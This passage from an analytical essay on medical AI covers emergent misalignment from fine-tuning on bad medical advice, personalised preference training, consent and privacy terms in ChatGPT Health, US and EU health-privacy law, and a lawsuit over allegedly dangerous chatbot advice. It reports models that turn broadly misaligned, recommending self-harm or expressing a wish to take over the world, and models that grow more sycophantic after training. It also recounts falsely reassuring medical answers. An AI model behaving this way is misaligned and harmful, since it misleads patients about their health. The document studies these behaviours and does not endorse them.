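Training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to medicine. Researchers first found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained on insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects, including health, also caused broad misbehaviour. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

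*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models recommending self-harm or expressing a desire to take over the world after training on datasets of harmful advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests this may happen because the model wrongly generalises from the examples to an "evil" persona. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so the content of the advice matters, not just the extra training.

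Mixing in ordinary data can dilute the effect, though it doesn't always. In the *Activation Oracles* experiments, half of the training data was general chat, and the bad medical advice caused negligible wider misbehaviour in both models tested. But *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, became misaligned after training on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat.

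In the same paper, the researchers selected a quarter of the bad examples and either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. Replacing them cut the rate of misbehaviour by about a third and improved answers to new medical questions, while deleting them had little measurable effect. Rewording the bad advice did not clearly help, so the correction itself seems to matter. For a model that was already misaligned, a short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than the same amount of training on general chat, even when the corrections concerned different questions.

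These experiments used deliberately bad advice, so they do not show how many accidental errors a clinical dataset can contain before the model's wider behaviour gets worse. They do suggest that if a doctor reviewing a hospital's training data finds a dangerous answer, it is better to replace it with a correct one than to delete it.

### Training against demographic bias

Preference optimisation could also reduce the group differences that counterfactual audits measure. When an audit finds that advice changes without a medical reason, developers could mark the medically appropriate answer as preferred for both patients and the biased answer as rejected, then train the model on these pairs with DPO.

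Choosing the pairs requires the same judgement as interpreting an audit, because some attributes, such as age, should change the advice. Rewarding identical answers could also teach the model to give everyone the same bad advice, so someone has to decide on the right answers before training.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report an improvement on bias for the Aloe models, but it may not carry over to other situations, given how those models did in the robot test. A convincing test would run a counterfactual audit on new cases before and after training, and check that the advice still changes when age or kidney function does.

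### Training for one person

If pooled preferences hide minorities, developers could instead train a model to tell individuals apart. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) introduced a version of DPO that does this. It learns a short code for each user from the answers she preferred and places it before her prompt. The codes are mixtures of shared components, so the model can use what it learned from one person to serve others with similar tastes. The loss combines two DPO losses:

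*L* = *α* *L*<sub>DPO</sub>(with the user's code) + (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>DPO</sub>(with a generic code)

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the training concentrates on individuals. New users get the generic code.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The topics were open conversation, personal values, controversial issues and emotional wellbeing, so the evidence is general rather than medical.

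| Model | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating compared with the original, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group of people. Tailoring to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Describing the person in the prompt scored low largely because it led to shorter answers, which people liked less, so the low score is weak evidence against telling a model about a patient.

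Individual values can matter a great deal in medicine even though the gain was small. People may mostly agree on what makes a pleasant conversation, but they differ on preference-sensitive decisions. A code learned from chat ratings would capture those differences poorly. It could record that the woman likes short, reassuring answers without recording how many bleeds she would accept to avoid a stroke. She also could not read or correct the code. A sentence in the prompt about her values is easier to check, provided the model has learned to act on it.

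Preference training also strengthened traits that people reward in the short term. On scales from 1 to 10, the two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers. In medicine, a patient who prefers to hear that her symptoms are harmless could gradually train a model to tell her so. Developers should therefore use patients' ratings to adjust the style of an answer, but clinicians' corrections for the facts.

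Simulated patients would be a poor substitute for real ones in testing this. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold its own conversations with the models, it reproduced the participants' overall ranking of them. But even when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. A developer who relied on simulated users could correctly conclude that a personalised model is more popular on average but misjudge what most individual patients want from it.

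## Consent and privacy in products, law and litigation

Suppose the 81-year-old woman considering apixaban connects her medical record to ChatGPT so it can find her latest creatinine result. She selects "Connect Health" and signs in to her hospital's website. She may have agreed to five things by doing this, though she probably thinks she agreed to one, and she might have refused some of them if OpenAI had asked about each separately.

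### Five permissions behind one button

Consent is valid only if a person is able to decide, knows what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. She should also be able to change her mind.

| Permission | What she needs to understand | Whether she can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | The company may receive everything in it, including notes about her mental health or relatives | Yes, if the company deletes its copy |
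| Using the record in answers | Which conversations can draw on it, and whether the chatbot asks first | For future answers, but old ones still contain the data |
| Remembering | A stored note can outlast the record it came from | Yes, if she knows the note exists |
| Training on her conversations | They help to build products for other people, and reviewers may read them | For the future, but a trained model can't easily unlearn them |
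| Offering advice she didn't ask for | The system examines new data on its own and may find something she would rather hear from a doctor | Yes, if the product has a way to turn it off |

Answering her question requires only the first two permissions. Memory may help with later questions, but it can also bring her medical history into conversations where she doesn't want it. Training mainly benefits the company and other patients, so agreeing to it is more like joining a study than seeing a doctor. Asking for the right dose of apixaban isn't evidence that she wants to take part.

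Even the first permission is broader than it looks. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the product's first version, warns that the connected data can include anything in a patient's record and advises people to connect their records only if they are comfortable with that. Google's experiment suggests that a short summary is enough for most questions, so a patient who wants one dose checked shares far more than the task requires.

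Unrequested advice is the hardest kind for a patient to consent to in advance, because she cannot know what the system will find. A reminder would have helped the patient in Google's experiment whose mammogram was overdue. But a system that looks for trends could also mistake the effect of a new watch for a change in a patient's heart rate, as ChatGPT did with a newspaper columnist. A patient might reasonably accept reminders about overdue tests but not comments on new results.

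A product could ask for each permission when it first matters, rather than use a single button to cover them all. For example, it could ask about memory when it is about to store its first note about a patient's health. The usual defence of the single button is that nobody reads long consent forms, which is a good reason not to show a patient five forms at once, but spreading out the requests also avoids that.

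### How ChatGPT Health's terms changed

OpenAI changed the terms of ChatGPT Health as it expanded the product. It released the first version to a small group in January 2026. In July it opened a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, to adults across the United States. In November it added Android phones, the desktop app and "dots", agents that keep working between conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Chats that can use the record | Does ChatGPT ask before each use? | Can OpenAI train on conversations that use it? |
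|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only those in a separate Health space | No | No |
| 23 July | Any | Yes, unless the user turns this off | No |
| 14 September | Any | Not by default, for new connections | No |
| 19 November | Any, including those with dots | Not by default | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised that health information would "never flow back" into other chats. The company dropped this separation in July because, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside the Health space. That figure doesn't show that users want their records available everywhere. Some would welcome ChatGPT remembering a food allergy when it suggests a restaurant, but others might not want their health history to appear while they plan a dinner with a friend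 looking on. OpenAI kept the separation for early users' existing Health chats, which it moved into a project with its own memory.

Since the September change, ChatGPT no longer asks Health users by default before using their data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain that more than 70% of these users had already allowed ChatGPT to use their data without asking each time, but they had made that choice when asked. Under the old default, anyone who found the requests annoying could stop them by choosing "always allow" once. Now the remaining users, who may be almost 30%, could lose privacy unless they discover that ChatGPT will not ask and find the setting that makes it ask. Constant requests do teach people to agree without reading, but OpenAI could have avoided that by asking everyone to choose once, when they connect, with neither option selected in advance.

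In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training settings, and an autumn version of its help page repeated the promise. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still excludes the synced records from training. But OpenAI may now train on "conversations that reference Connected Health Accounts data, and content derived from it", depending on the user's settings.

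OpenAI's protections for synced records do not cover everything ChatGPT repeats from them. The entry "creatinine 1.6" in the woman's record is not training data, but if she asks why she needs the half dose and ChatGPT answers that her creatinine is 1.6, OpenAI may be able to train on the exchange. Similarly, OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations that use those records.

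OpenAI says it made the change to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. The benefit is real, since conversations about real records could help developers find mistakes such as treating old medicines as current. OpenAI also says that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats, which lowers the risk that a model will reveal a patient's creatinine level to someone else. These are good reasons to ask patients for permission, but permission is still necessary. Someone who connected her record in July did so under the stricter promise, and the notice does not explain whether the new terms apply to her earlier conversations. In the notice, OpenAI says only that it may give users additional notice of important changes.

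Proactive updates began before the November expansion. The autumn help page already described messages about newly synced records and trends in Apple Health data. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that dots can now use connected health data for reminders and suggestions. Since late October, some paying US users have also been able to get texts from their dots. OpenAI sends these through another company, Linq. The texting feature shares the dot's connections to other services, so a health reminder could presumably arrive as a text. A patient who agreed to let ChatGPT read her record may not expect news about it to pass through a company she doesn't know or appear on her phone's lock screen.

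### Taking permission back

OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the current help page, explains how to disconnect a record. But disconnecting it withdraws only part of what the patient agreed to. To withdraw the rest, she would have to do several things:

1. Disconnect each account, after which OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days.
2. Delete the conversations that mention her record, because they stay in her chat history.
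3. Delete any memories that those conversations created.
4. Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" if she doesn't want OpenAI to train on the conversations she keeps.

She can also ask OpenAI to delete her personal data through its privacy portal. None of this would remove what a model had already learned. The help page lists no separate switch for proactive updates and doesn't explain whether choosing "Always ask" stops them.

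She also has uneven control over what she shares. She can choose which categories of data to share from Apple Health or its Android equivalent, Health Connect. For hospital records, the help page describes choosing which providers to connect, but not which parts of a provider's record to include. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, points out that patients cannot easily share a cholesterol result while withholding psychiatric records from the same source. In the January version, users could tell ChatGPT not to mention sensitive topics, but this affected its answers, not the data the company received.

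The product lets patients correct some errors by marking a medicine as no longer current or adding a missing illness. This should prevent some of the mistakes about time that Google's researchers found. OpenAI also tells users to connect only their own records and to use a separate account or project for anyone else's, which should reduce mix-ups between carers and patients.

Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude in January 2026. In the announcement, it promised that users would have to opt in, could choose exactly what to share, and could disconnect or change Claude's permissions at any time. The promised choice over what to share went further than what OpenAI's help page describes for hospital records. Anthropic also promised not to train models on users' health data, but "health data" could mean only the records or also conversations about them. OpenAI's July promise covered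 both and its November notice covers only the records, so patients should check which meaning a company intends.

### Where HIPAA stops

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not protect all medical information. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the clearinghouses that process their billing data. It also applies to their business associates, which are companies that handle patient information on their behalf and must sign an agreement to safeguard it.

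A consumer chatbot usually falls outside HIPAA because its developer provides it to the patient rather than on behalf of her hospital. The hospital must follow HIPAA when it releases her record, but the law does not cover the copy she sends to OpenAI. The company offers no business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT, though it sells hospitals other products that support HIPAA compliance. Legal protection for the same creatinine result can therefore depend on whether she or her hospital gives it to OpenAI.

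In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that sharing records with ChatGPT Health would remove their HIPAA protection. The shared copy does lose that protection, but the hospital's own copy keeps it. She also warned in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time, as it did with its training terms in November.

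OpenAI promises not to sell personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that break such promises. In 2023 the telemedicine company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after it shared health information with advertising platforms despite telling customers it would not. The FTC also requires health apps outside HIPAA to report certain data breaches. An article quoted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that no federal rule would stop OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser.

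This protection is weaker than HIPAA because it depends heavily on what the company has promised. A company that changes its promise before changing its practice is harder to accuse of deception. But in 2024 the FTC warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms to allow AI training on data collected under stricter terms. OpenAI published its November change, so a complaint would probably depend on whether users noticed the change and whether it applied to older conversations.

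A company's privacy promises also become less certain if the company changes owners. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data became an asset in a court-supervised sale. OpenAI's privacy notice allows it to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction.

### Laws that separate the permissions

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closer to treating each permission separately. It generally requires a company to get consent before collecting health data, and separate consent before sharing it. A company can collect data without consent if it needs the data to provide a service the person requested. The law counts any processing of the data as collection.

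Reading the woman's creatinine to answer her question is probably part of the service she requested. Training a future model on the exchange is much harder to count as part of that service, so OpenAI would probably need her consent. Consent under the law requires a clear, voluntary act, and agreeing to general terms of use is not enough. Leaving a training setting switched on probably would not count either. Consumers can sue under the law, and the first case, against Amazon, began in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information in Health may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

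Most Americans live in states without such a law. Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) would extend privacy protections to consumer health apps nationwide. The Senate's health committee advanced it on 30 July 2026, but it has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Austria notes that the bill would not require a chatbot to tell patients which records shaped an answer.

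The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which a company may process only on certain legal grounds, such as explicit consent. Consent must be specific to each purpose and as easy to withdraw as to give, and silence or a box ticked in advance does not count. Under these rules, a company relying on consent would find it hard to justify using a patient's record in every chat by default, or making her search her history for conversations to delete.

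OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the January release, and the current product is available only in the United States. Europeans can still type their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT, and the GDPR applies to that information too.

### Whether a health chatbot is a medical device

Privacy law controls who receives the woman's creatinine result, but not whether the dose ChatGPT suggests is right. That is a matter for medical-device law, if it applies. In the United States, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can judge that intention from the maker's claims and other evidence, such as the product's design.

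In 2016 Congress exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. The second exemption does not cover advice to patients, who are less able to spot a bad recommendation.

OpenAI states that Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This is easy to accept when ChatGPT explains how someone's sleep has changed, but harder if it reads the woman's record and tells her that she should take the half dose of apixaban because of her age and creatinine. A general-purpose chatbot can do both in one conversation, while device law developed around products with a defined use. Requiring approval for every health answer would be unworkable, but exempting the whole product because of a disclaimer would leave its riskiest uses without an independent check. The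 FDA could instead focus on particular functions, such as recommending doses from a connected record, and require evidence that those are safe.

### Winters v. OpenAI

On 22 July 2026, a day before the nationwide release of Health in ChatGPT, Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he filed the case in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often with spiritual guidance, and that this led him to delay getting care.

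According to the complaint, as Austria describes it, Winters spent weeks asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. It allegedly told him that a new tenderness was "not something dangerous" and that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. He survived but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home. Blair (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o in *Former pastor claims he almost died from ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice*.

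These are allegations, and we can't tell from a few quoted sentences what else ChatGPT told Winters over several weeks. He would also have to show that the advice caused the delay and that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm. OpenAI has said about its health product, though not in reply to his particular claims, that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals.

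If the quotations are accurate, they show a danger of tailoring that doesn't depend on medical records. A religious patient may reasonably want a chatbot to speak in terms of his faith, but his faith doesn't change the chance that he has a clot. The alleged sentence about God makes continued illness seem unlikely, and a believer may find it more convincing than the same reassurance in medical language. A general disclaimer would do little to correct a specific statement that a symptom is not dangerous.

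CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users. States wrote their licensing laws for human practitioners, so the first accusation raises the question of when a chatbot's answer counts as medical practice rather than information. The more personal the answer, the more it resembles what a doctor does. An article on the causes of leg pain is clearly information, while telling one man that his new tenderness is harmless is much closer to a diagnosis.

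Winters's lawyers want the court to pause OpenAI's health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors have examined them. Winters used an earlier version of the chatbot with no connected records, so his experience is not direct evidence about the newer product. The tests in which ChatGPT Health underestimated some emergencies are better evidence for an audit.

### Telling patients which records an answer used

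Austria, a former emergency and critical care nurse who teaches health data privacy, proposes that every patient-specific answer or suggestion based on connected records include a record coverage statement. The statement would list the health systems and dates the chatbot had searched and the categories of records the patient had excluded. For the woman considering apixaban, it might read: "This answer used medicines and test results from one hospital, January 2024 to August 2026. It did not use mental health records. Other records may be missing."

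Such a statement would help most when an answer sounds complete but isn't. If another hospital had treated her for a bleeding ulcer, she would see that ChatGPT had searched only one hospital's records and could mention the ulcer herself. A doctor reading the answer would also know what to check. *What is ChatGPT Health?* said that the product could cite records when applicable, but citations identify only the records the system found, so they wouldn't show her that others were missing.

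The statement should come from the software's log of what it put in the prompt, because Basu's experiment suggests that a model's explanation of what influenced its answer is unreliable. A log can show that the model received the woman's creatinine result, but not whether it used the result properly.

A date range could also mislead her. "January 2024 to August 2026" sounds current, but her only creatinine result in that period might date from February 2024. When an answer depends on a few facts, it would be more useful to list each one with its date, such as "Creatinine 1.1, February 2024. No recent weight found." She could then see that she needs a new test before anyone sets her dose. The rest of the coverage statement could go behind a link, since patients will stop reading a long notice that appears under every answer.

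Stating which records an answer left out creates a small privacy problem. If "It did not use mental health records" appears only when a patient has excluded them, anyone who sees the answer can infer that she probably has some. Showing everyone the same list of possible exclusions would avoid this, but her doctor would learn less from it.

A coverage statement would not have prevented what Winters alleges. It could have included the fact that ChatGPT had no records, but he already knew that. By his account, he needed advice to get medical care.

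The proposal also can't remove the danger of withholding information. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo describes going to hospital with a kidney stone and developing an infection. A junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it with ChatGPT, which had her medical history and warned that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. This is one success story from someone promoting the product, but it illustrates a real danger. If she had left the old infection out of her history, ChatGPT would have had no basis for the warning.

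Since the 1970s, US federal rules have set strict consent requirements for sharing records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems, because patients who fear exposure may avoid treatment. Austria cites a 2016 Oregon study in which some of the 76 people interviewed said these rules made it harder to coordinate care.

The woman who fears bleeding could face this conflict over a past depression. Her therapist's notes are irrelevant to a decision about apixaban, but it matters whether she still takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, because drugs of that type can increase the risk of bleeding when combined with a blood thinner. If she withholds everything related to her mental health, ChatGPT may underestimate that risk. She would learn from a coverage statement that ChatGPT had not seen those records, but not that they contained something important.

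Separating medicines from notes would solve much of this problem, because she could share her full list of medicines and withhold what she told her therapist. The list would still suggest that she has been treated for depression, so ChatGPT can't check for interactions without some loss of privacy. If she wants to exclude the list, the product should first tell her that it can't rule out dangerous combinations and suggest that she ask a pharmacist to check for them.
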